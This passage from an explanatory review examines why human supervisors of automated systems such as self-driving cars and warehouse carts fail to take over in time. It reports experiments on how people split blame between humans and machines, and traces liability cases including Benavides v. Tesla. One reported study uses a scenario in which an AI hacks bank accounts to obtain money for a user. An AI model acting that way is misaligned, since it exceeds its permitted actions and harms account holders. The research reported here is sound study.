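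In the Uber crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The fastest average takeover time in any of the 129 studies was more than three times as long. Even if the car had sounded an alert when its radar first detected Herzberg, Vasquez would have had 5.6 seconds, which is at the low end of the recommended range. To operate safely, a car with those sensors needed an operator who was already watching when an alarm sounded.

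### Looking at the road without understanding it

Even people who are watching may fail to take over in time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers in real cars supervised automation that worked very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path.

The researchers had told some drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and the car reminded drivers to pay attention. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the object. They did not realize they had to act, apparently because they expected the car to respond.

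*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching. The automation had no consistent effect on when drivers first looked at a hazard, but drivers using it began to brake or steer later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed, whereas a driver supervising the automation has a reason to wait and see whether the car will deal with it.

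That wait counts as part of the time to understand and decide in the time budget, and a camera pointed at the driver's eyes can't detect it. It also supports the earlier objection to comparing Vasquez with an ordinary attentive driver, since an operator who was used to the Uber car might have seen Herzberg and still expected the car to brake. But most drivers on the test track avoided the object, so watching the road would still have helped.

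### Why better automation can make monitoring worse

A more reliable machine encourages more of the learned carelessness described earlier. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, an operator can ignore it for an hour without consequence 999 times out of 1,000. She also gets little practice at noticing failures or dealing with them.

The effect on safety depends on how much the machine improves and how much the monitoring declines:

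accidents = dangerous failures × share of failures that the supervisor misses.

Suppose the warehouse can choose between three versions of the software for its carts. All the numbers in this table are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, and every missed failure causes an accident:

| Per 1,000 hours | Old software | Better software | Best software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 10 | 2 | 1 |
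| Share the supervisor misses | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Accidents | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Failures she catches | 9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With the old software, a supervisor who works 40 hours a week sees a dangerous failure about every two and a half weeks, so she stays alert and misses few. The better software fails a fifth as often, but she misses six times as large a share of the failures, so accidents rise by 20 percent. The best software fails a tenth as often, which more than makes up for her inattention. In general, an improvement reduces accidents only if it cuts failures by a larger factor than it raises the share that the supervisor misses.

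Better automation can therefore make monitoring worse and the warehouse safer at the same time. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

With the best software in the example, the supervisor goes about six months between failures and then misses more than half of them, so she has the excuse, discussed earlier, that most people would have done the same. Yet her employer can truthfully say that the carts have never been safer, which makes it tempting to see her as the cause of an accident.

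### Measured effects of countermeasures

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught more failures when the automation's reliability changed every ten minutes. An employer could copy this by making good automation worse from time to time, but that would usually do more harm than good. If the warehouse made its best software fail as often as the old software, and the supervisor became as alert as they were with the old software, accidents would rise from 0.6 to 1 per 1,000 hours.

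Staged failures, in which the cart would stop by itself anyway, are more promising. If nine staged failures for every real one kept her equally alert, she would miss only a tenth of the real ones, and accidents would fall to 0.1. This assumes that staged failures work as well as real ones. Bainbridge thought that artificially increasing a computer's failures was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. She mentions an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She preferred to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, which gives them practice without making the machine look unreliable.

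**Monitoring attention.** As the test-track experiments showed, reminders can keep people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel without making them understand that they need to act. Reminders would still help with someone who is looking at a phone, the problem Uber's camera system addressed after the crash. Cruder checks irritate people who are already doing what the check requires. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a 2024 interview study, Tesla users complained that the car prompted them to hold the wheel when their hands were already on it. One said the car sometimes switched the automation off for this reason, which creates the kind of sudden takeover the check is supposed to make safer.

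**Training and practice.** Drivers take over about a second faster the second time, a large gain when the average is under three seconds. They also respond about half a second faster when they can anticipate the request to take over. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent about monitoring automation, and that simple practice does not overcome this. It also finds that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when it is wrong.

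**A second operator.** Two people monitoring the same system rarely have independent lapses, because the same uneventful hours make both complacent and each may rely on the other. If each misses 60 percent of failures, together they will usually miss more than the 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6) expected if their lapses were independent. The 2010 review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. A second person is probably more useful for stopping deliberate lapses, such as watching a show, than for catching what a bored colleague overlooks.

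**Sharing the task.** Some engineers want to keep the human driving and let the machine step in. *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* (Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 24 people in a driving simulator, where an oncoming motorcycle suddenly entered their lane. A motor in the steering wheel helped them swerve, with three levels of force, the strongest of which overrode the driver. Data from a distracted driver suggested that stronger help made a collision less likely, though even the strongest could not always prevent one because the motorcycle appeared so late. *Adaptive automation* (2018) tested automation that switches on when the driver looks away. Its drives lasted less than six minutes on an empty track without emergencies, so it can't show whether this would prevent crashes.

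### When a monitor adds safety

A person is most useful when failures develop slowly. Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown if the plant can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, an automatic system has to respond, however expensive it is. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built. For failures that develop at intermediate speeds, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until they can do it without thinking.

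Several minutes are not always enough, as the almost two hours at Three Mile Island showed. The machine should also fail obviously. Bainbridge warns that automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. For example, a cart with a worn wheel might stay in its lane all morning by steering slightly to the left, and its supervisor would notice nothing until the wheel came off.

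Even a poor monitor can prevent some accidents. In every 1,000 hours, the supervisor of the best software catches 0.4 failures that would otherwise injure someone. That is a benefit as long as she does not cause accidents by intervening wrongly and the employer does not remove a better protection because she is there.

Suppose the carts also have an automatic brake that catches 80 percent of failures, which is also an assumed number. The brake alone would reduce accidents to 0.2 per 1,000 hours. Adding the supervisor would reduce them to 0.12, if the supervisor is as likely to catch the failures the brake misses as any others. Replacing the brake with the supervisor would triple accidents from 0.2 to 0.6. Uber made a similar swap when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking and relied on its operator.

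### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower or less careful. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The two figures cover different drivers and situations, so simulators may not account for the whole difference.

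Other features of the experiments probably make people perform better than they would at work. Participants know researchers are studying them, and many expect something to happen. In 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions, so they had often just practised. The sessions are also too short to reproduce months of uneventful supervision. Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency within about 20 minutes, and the test-track drivers had only half an hour of reliable automation before the object appeared.

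The averages also leave out people who never responded, because they have no takeover time to count. For a similar reason, Zhang and colleagues caution that their results cannot establish a safe time budget. Crashes depend on the rare driver who takes extremely long to respond, perhaps because he has fallen asleep, and an experiment with twenty alert volunteers is unlikely to include him.

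## Experiments on whom people blame

An ordinary person often can't do what an overseer's job requires. Elish also claims that people blame the overseer anyway, and psychologists test this mostly with vignettes, short written stories about an accident. Participants, usually volunteers from an online platform, read a story and rate how much each party is to blame, or divide the blame between the parties. Different groups read slightly different versions. If the versions differ only in whether the car has a steering wheel, any difference in blame beyond chance comes from the steering wheel.

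Vignettes have an advantage over headlines because researchers can easily change a detail, such as whether the driver was paying attention, and see whether people assign blame differently. Nobody can rerun the Uber crash with an attentive driver to see what newspapers would have written.

### When both drivers make a mistake

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020). Their stories featured cars with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and in the two studies described here, a pedestrian died in every story. Participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The researchers analyzed the two ratings together.

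In one version the main driver was on a safe course until the backup swerved into the pedestrian. Only the backup had made a mistake, and participants rated it about 64 points higher than the main driver in the first study (786 people) and 58 points higher in the second (382 people). Whether the backup was a human or a machine made almost no difference. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) report a similar result from three studies with 628 people, which used stories about driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine.

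In the other version, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to swerve, so both made a mistake. Participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in both studies. Most of this gap came from leniency towards the machine. When machines filled both roles, their ratings averaged 68. For the same mistakes, a machine main driver with a human backup received 57, and a machine backup with a human main driver received 53.

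The gap was smaller in later studies. It was about 11 points when the researchers presented the stories as realistic newspaper articles to 375 people, and 2.6 points when they repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Chance is unlikely to explain the result in a sample that large, and 33 of the 40 demographic groups in it leaned towards blaming the human, but 2.6 points out of 100 is very little. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may go too easy on car manufacturers after crashes in which both the human and the machine made mistakes. Their first two studies support this warning much better than the nationally representative one does.

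### Drivers who had little chance to react

Participants judged a person more harshly than a machine for the same mistake. But nothing in those stories suggested that the human backup lacked the time or ability to swerve, so the stories don't match the situation Elish describes. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested that situation more directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* by varying how able the driver was to take over.

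They recruited 250 people with driving licenses and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's car drives itself successfully for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. The stories differed only in what Robyn had been doing:

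- paying full attention to the car and the road
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds
- wondering what to have for dinner for a few seconds
- reading news articles on the car's screen for a few minutes
- daydreaming about holiday plans

Participants rated on 100-point scales how aware Robyn, the driver, would be of the situation, whether she could take control successfully, and how responsible Robyn, the vehicle and the manufacturer each were for the accident. They held Robyn mainly responsible, rating the vehicle about 65 points lower and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. They did not rate the vehicle or the manufacturer as more responsible when Robyn was distracted.

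The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that breaks an effect into steps, to see whether participants made any allowance for Robyn's reduced ability. If they had, the ratings would have formed a chain:

distraction → less awareness → less ability to take over → less responsibility

The data supported the first two links. Participants thought a distracted Robyn was much less aware, and each point of lost awareness went with a loss of 0.45 points in ability. The last link was close to zero, with each point of lost ability reducing Robyn's responsibility by only 0.07 points. At that rate, participants would assign about 3.5 points less responsibility to a driver they considered 50 points less able, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 3.5 points more to 11.5 points less. The study therefore rules out a large reduction in responsibility for inability, but not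 a modest one.

Participants also held distracted drivers somewhat more responsible than the attentive one. That makes more sense for a driver who looks for a podcast than for one whose mind wanders, because choosing to look away is a fault as well as a handicap. The earlier discussion of warehouse supervisors treated picking up a phone as worse than drifting off, but these participants rated the two kinds of distraction similarly. They may have missed the difference, since they explained their ratings with similar arguments. The comparison between short and long distractions is also doubtful, because the story about holiday plans, as printed in the paper, says that Robyn stopped paying attention for "a few seconds", just as the story about dinner does.

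Participants' written explanations resemble the tracing argument. Many wrote that the driver had made a commitment by buying or driving such a car, or should have known from the manual that it needed supervision. Only a few mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react, and they held the driver less responsible. Four in five participants had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car, so most had little or no experience of how hard it is to keep watching one.

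### An override that nobody has time to use

Robyn may have attracted blame just by having a steering wheel. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people hold a person more responsible for an AI system's mistake if that person could in theory have taken control, even without the time or ability to do so.

*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a man or woman who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it swerves into traffic and badly hurts two people. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself. The other half read that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had not been using. Those who read about the manual mode condemned the owner more on questions about moral responsibility,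 deserved criticism and punishment, and their own anger. The researchers found the same effect with a surgical robot that cut a healthy artery, an AI radiologist that missed a tumor, and a stock-picking program that lost a widow's savings.

A further study looked for the reason by having 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, participants were more likely to see the human as a cause of the accident and to imagine that he could have prevented it by taking over. By the same reasoning, people would blame a warehouse supervisor more if she had a stop button on her desk, even if the carts moved too fast for her to use it in time.

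This is somewhat reasonable, because a manual mode also means the owner could have chosen to drive the car himself from the start. But in the story, the car drives more safely than people do, so letting it drive was the careful choice.

Participants in these experiments still considered the manufacturer, or the hospital in the medical stories, more liable than the person, although the manual mode narrowed the difference. The person absorbed only part of the blame, and so protected the company less than Elish's metaphor suggests.

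When Arnestad and colleagues asked 97 Americans to choose between two self-driving cars, most preferred the one with a manual mode, even though it cost 10 percent more and drove better by itself. A manufacturer that adds a manual mode can therefore please its customers while shifting some of the blame for crashes onto them.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports an experiment in which participants considered a supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI or robot was supervised than when it was completely autonomous. Participants held the other people and companies connected with the machine more responsible when it was autonomous.

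### Passengers and ambulance crews

If having an override makes people blame the human more, removing it should reduce that blame. Beckers and colleagues cite four earlier studies of crashes involving cars with no steering wheel, pedals or other means of taking over. People held the human less responsible, and the vehicle or its manufacturer more responsible, than when the human was driving.

But people still hold the human partly responsible. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, ran seven experiments in which 2,668 people judged one of three occupants after a car injured a pedestrian: the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three could control the car, but participants held the two occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. The result was the same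 for participants in China and South Korea, and even when the person being judged was not in the car.

Participants expected these occupants to foresee what might happen if they used a driverless car, but did not think the occupants had more control. This is the tracing argument again, though such foresight is a lot to expect of someone who has only hailed a taxi. The result is compatible with the shift of blame towards manufacturers, because Zhai and colleagues compared occupants with one another. A driverless taxi's passenger can be blamed more than an ordinary taxi's passenger and still far less than the company.

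People who would have to ride in such vehicles for work may hold themselves even more responsible. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. The crew of this imagined ambulance would not need to touch the steering wheel or pedals. For ordinary driving, 21 chose the onboard crew, 8 chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 chose the fire department. For emergency driving, the numbers were 19, 9 and 6, although the staff trusted the vehicle less in an emergency. The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned the crew about 85 percent of the responsibility on average.

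These answers are striking because the crew might be treating a patient during a crash. But the survey did not describe a specific crash or say whether the crew could intervene, so respondents may have assumed that someone on board was still in charge, as in today's ambulances. One respondent was unwilling to use automated driving if drivers might be held responsible for crashes while it was on.

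### Why some studies find more blame for the machine

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, seem to contradict the studies of shared control. In two experiments, 198 and 317 people read several stories in which a human or machine driver made a mistake and crashed. They blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistakes, but the difference was small, and in the second experiment it was unclear for simple driving situations. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* mentions another study in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe one caused by humans, and thought its victims deserved more compensation.

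Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed machines more in unfamiliar situations, such as having to cross the center line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. The researchers had expected less blame because these situations are harder for a machine. Participants did consider them harder for machines, and also expected machines to make more mistakes. One possible reason for the greater blame is that people want a machine to meet a higher standard before it may drive them around.

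The main difference from the studies of shared control is that each of these cars had only one driver, so participants who judged the machine had no human in the car to blame instead. Awad and colleagues found that the presence of a human mattered in their own experiments too. A machine that failed to avoid a pedestrian received a rating of about 76 when it drove alone, but only 60 when a human backup had also failed.

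Who made the harmful choice also affects blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about a user who asks an AI system for money, which the system gets by hacking into bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user had also told it to hack the accounts, the AI's rating fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants considered the human the greater cause, whether or not the AI had specified the hacking. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered participants' causal ratings of the user but not of the AI.

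That last result means that leaving the developer out of a study can make the human look worse. The way participants assign blame also affects the results. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more if they think it has a humanlike mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who saw the AI this way tended to blame the company less if they had to divide the blame between the parties, but not if they rated each party separately. When the shares must add up to 100, giving more blame to the AI leaves less for the others. This difference in method can't explain why Awad and Franklin reached different results, because both used separate ratings.

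The findings fit together better when set beside what the human in each story could do:

| Study | Human's position | Whom participants judged more harshly |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues | Drives alone, or is absent | The machine, slightly |
| Awad and colleagues, one mistake | Shares control with a machine | Whichever made the mistake |
| Awad and colleagues, two mistakes | Shares control with a machine | The human, by 3 to 17 points |
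| Beckers and colleagues | Must take over at once | The human, by a wide margin |
| Arnestad and colleagues | Could in theory take over | The manufacturer, but less so than without a manual mode |
| Zhai and colleagues | Passenger without controls | Occupants of driverless cars, compared with taxi passengers |

People judge a machine harshly when it acts alone, but more leniently when a person nearby had the job of preventing the accident, so they do not generally prefer to blame humans. This is a narrower version of Elish's claim, but it covers most of the arrangements she has in mind, since an overseer by definition has that job.

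Participants in Franklin's experiments made allowances for difficulty. In the second experiment, they gave drivers about 73 points of blame per story in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. Beckers found almost no allowance for a driver who was less able to respond. People may excuse a driver when the situation would have been too hard for anyone, but not when the driver's attention has lapsed, even if hours of supervising the car caused the lapse. No experiment has compared the two kinds of excuse directly, so this is a guess.

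### Loan officers, drone overseers and robots

Outside driving, people often have to assign responsibility without knowing which member of a team caused the harm. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of a two-member team that processes bank loans, with about 1,800 participants in total. The team does something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story gives no reason to suspect one member more than the other. Participants held a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human.

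People held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human, even when they imagined being the employee themselves. In the fourth study, people who imagined themselves in the job gave the employee 56 points of responsibility with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one. People who judged someone else gave higher scores, 64 and 55. The second study suggests that people held the employee more responsible because they saw the AI as less free to make its own decisions. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

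In Faas, Uth and colleagues' *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people made decisions themselves rather than imagining making them. They watched videos of ten drone flights that each ran into trouble, and had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system grayed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or only one. In the last flight every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash.

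Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one action also made the most accurate decisions in the earlier flights, since the AI had been programmed to leave them the right answer. Participants did not hold the system's developer more responsible when they had less choice.

Many approval steps consist of accepting or rejecting one proposal. People doing this may feel they had no real choice, but the experiments on manual modes suggest that outsiders would notice the option to reject and blame them for not using it. Faas and colleagues asked only the overseers, so their study can't show how much overseers and outsiders would disagree.

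Experiments with robots are smaller and less consistent. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025), a philosophical paper on robot errors, describes a study by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, but blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as its human partner. The paper also cites a study with the opposite tendency, in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed less able to act for themselves.

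The way a robot is presented can also change whom people blame. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), 36 people worked with a single robot, which the researchers presented either as one agent called Ping or as two, Ping and Pong. When there was only Ping, all 12 participants attributed the robot's mistakes to Ping. When Ping and Pong each had their own part of the robot, 8 of 12 attributed a sorting mistake to Pong alone, and when they shared the body, 8 of 12 attributed it to both. The differences in a second task could be due to chance. With only 12 people in each group, the study shows only that a name and a voice can redirect blame within a machine, which could benefit whoever chooses the names.

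### Mock jurors and generative AI

An AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages, so a court has to assign any blame people place on it to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign that blame. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI, such as an AI system that deletes a business's files. The jurors first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

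In the first round, 36 percent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Three of them happened to begin with the same division and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

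Juror A transferred all of the AI's fault to the company. Juror B kept the other parties' shares in the same proportion to one another. Juror C shifted the AI's share to the victim and the user, and also reduced the company's share.

In 73 percent of the decisions that had assigned fault to the AI, the victim, the user or both ended up with a noticeably larger share. That figure overstates the problem because it includes juror B, who only rescaled the numbers. It is also based on the assumption that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, which is a reasonable legal position but not the only one. The victim or user ended up with more than proportional rescaling would have given them in 27 percent of these decisions. So there is some tendency to shift a machine's fault onto the people around it, but most jurors who blamed the AI did not show it.

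In a third round, the researchers taught the jurors rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on payments, such as a rule that a victim who is at least half at fault gets nothing. The jurors saw the resulting payments on the screen as they entered their percentages. They moved a party across such a threshold in only 10 of 258 decisions under these rules, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without thresholds. Jurors who did so and explained why usually gave a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money.

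The users in these cases had given the AI its instructions, so they were not overseers in Elish's sense. In some of the stories, the researchers intended the users to bear most of the fault. The study is better evidence about what happens to a machine's share of the blame than about whether people blame a user who had no control.

### What the stories leave out

Participants know that nobody died. They read a few neutral sentences and move a slider, without seeing a grieving family or a video of the crash. Awad and colleagues argue that hypothetical cases mislead mostly about what people would do themselves, and less about how they judge others. They also note that press coverage of the Uber crash focused on the distracted driver, as their results would suggest. They collected the data for their first two studies in 2017, before that crash, so its coverage can't have influenced those answers.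 But one crash is a weak test, and the first official to comment on it excused the driver.

The wording of these studies also makes their results harder to interpret. Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was, and deliberately left the word open to legal, causal and moral interpretations. A participant could give Robyn 90 points because supervising the car was Robyn's job, without feeling that Robyn had behaved badly. Arnestad's questions about anger and punishment come closer to measuring blame. Saying that a driver "failed to take over" may also steer participants, because it describes the crash as something the driver did wrong. Saying instead that the car gave the driver one second's warning would describe the same event but might produce a different rating.

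The facts in a vignette are also certain, which is rare in real cases. Participants knew that Robyn was reading the news, whereas Vasquez and the prosecutors never agreed on which phone she was looking at. Even the mock jurors worked alone, with no other jurors to persuade them and no lawyers to argue about what a careful person would have done.

Lawyers could make a considerable difference to a case like Robyn's. Beckers and colleagues did not tell their participants how quickly people lose concentration when they supervise a reliable machine, and they consider it an open question whether knowing this would have changed the ratings. A defense lawyer could call an expert to explain it, and the manufacturer's lawyer could respond by reading out the warning in the manual.

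## Who is held liable in court

Mock jurors divide fault in a few minutes, and nobody has to pay as a result. A real accident can lead to criminal charges, a lawsuit for damages and a contract dispute, and a different party can be held liable in each.

A criminal case can end in a conviction, which the defendant can't pass on to an insurer. In a civil case, the victim seeks money. An employer usually has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, and its insurer often covers the payment. A contract can settle in advance who bears a loss, but only between the people who agreed to it. If a warehouse gives up its right to sue the company that made its carts, an injured visitor can still sue that company. After the Uber crash, the operator was convicted of a crime, and the company paid the victim's family.

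### Pilots and autopilots

Under the US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. The rule makes no exception for time on autopilot. It gives the pilot authority along with responsibility, and lets the pilot break other flight rules in an emergency as far as the emergency requires. But the pilot's responsibility doesn't depend on having accurate information or enough time to act, so it is the same with a false airspeed reading and ten seconds as with good instruments and an hour.

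US courts have consistently upheld pilots' responsibility for planes flying on autopilot, Elish wrote in Slate, summarizing her study with Hwang of autopilot lawsuits. In an early case, *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a small private plane and an Army plane on autopilot had collided. The court held that the Army crew still had a duty to keep a lookout.

The defendant in *Brouse*, however, was the US government, so the government paid for the crew's carelessness. Similarly, a treaty covering most international flights makes the airline compensate injured passengers or their families up to a limit, whether or not anyone was careless. Elish mentions that human operators tend to become "liability sponges", but in civil cases the employer often pays when the pilot is blamed. The pilot can still lose a license, a career or a reputation.

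Drivers of their own cars have no employer to pay for them.

### A driver convicted in California

On December 29, 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At the time, Autopilot did not stop for red lights.

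Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. It was probably the first US felony case against a driver using a widely sold driver-assistance system, but prosecutors did not mention Autopilot in the charging documents. The car's data indicated that he had a hand on the wheel but had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation and later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

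Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. The victims' families sued both Tesla and Riad, because a civil court can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. A criminal court trying only the driver decides whether he is guilty, and it considers another party's fault only if that fault bears on his guilt.

### The Key Largo crash

A jury divided responsibility in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's limit on such roads was 45 mph, but McGee used the accelerator to go 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

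According to the facts both sides agreed on in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second, he had around 11 seconds to see it. He said nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, and he knew stopping at signs was his job. He therefore had the time, information and authority to stop, and lacked only attention. Like Vasquez, he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone in the strict sense.

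Tesla also had several chances to reduce the risk. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not warn McGee about them or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert, which McGee could not see because he was looking at the floor.

In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and kept using Autopilot. He had received one earlier on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla's records showed this misuse, but the company did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

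Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the claims before trial but let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had warned drivers adequately. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life", according to Fortune (2025).

### What the jury's percentages cost

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

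McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). His 67 percent share of the fault comes to about $86 million, which very few drivers could pay. Tesla therefore got by far the larger bill despite its smaller share of the fault, and the victims can recover McGee's share only as far as his settlement covered it.

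The same percentages would have defeated a claim by McGee himself in most US states, where a person who bears most of the fault recovers nothing. That rule matters because most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. Suppose a driver loses $10 million in a crash and a jury finds him 67 percent responsible. The manufacturer pays $3.3 million in a state that reduces damages by his share of the fault, and nothing in a state that bars claims by people who are mostly at fault. The same jury would have made it pay a bystander for the same conduct.

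### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending.

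In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was speeding, looking away and pressing the accelerator. It said that no car in the world in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The victims' experts had named three features that the car lacked:

- software that blocks Autopilot on roads it was not designed for
- a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road
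- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that none of these was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when it was made. It adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. Uber had the same concern about its own software.

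These arguments are stronger against some features than others. One of the victims' experts never concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged in this crash, which weakens the case about braking. The experts also conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone in an ordinary car. But it matters less whether other manufacturers used driver-monitoring cameras, because Tesla already had a record of 23 strikeouts and needed no new technology to suspend Autopilot for a driver who kept ignoring warnings. A suspension might not have saved Benavides Leon, however, since McGee might have reached for his phone anyway.

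The amount may also change. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla also argued that the US Constitution limits them to no more than that share. These are the approximate results, in millions of dollars:

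| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | 43 | 200 | 243 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | 43 | 128 | 170 |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | 43 | 43 | 85 |
| No punitive damages | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Judgment reversed in Tesla's favor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

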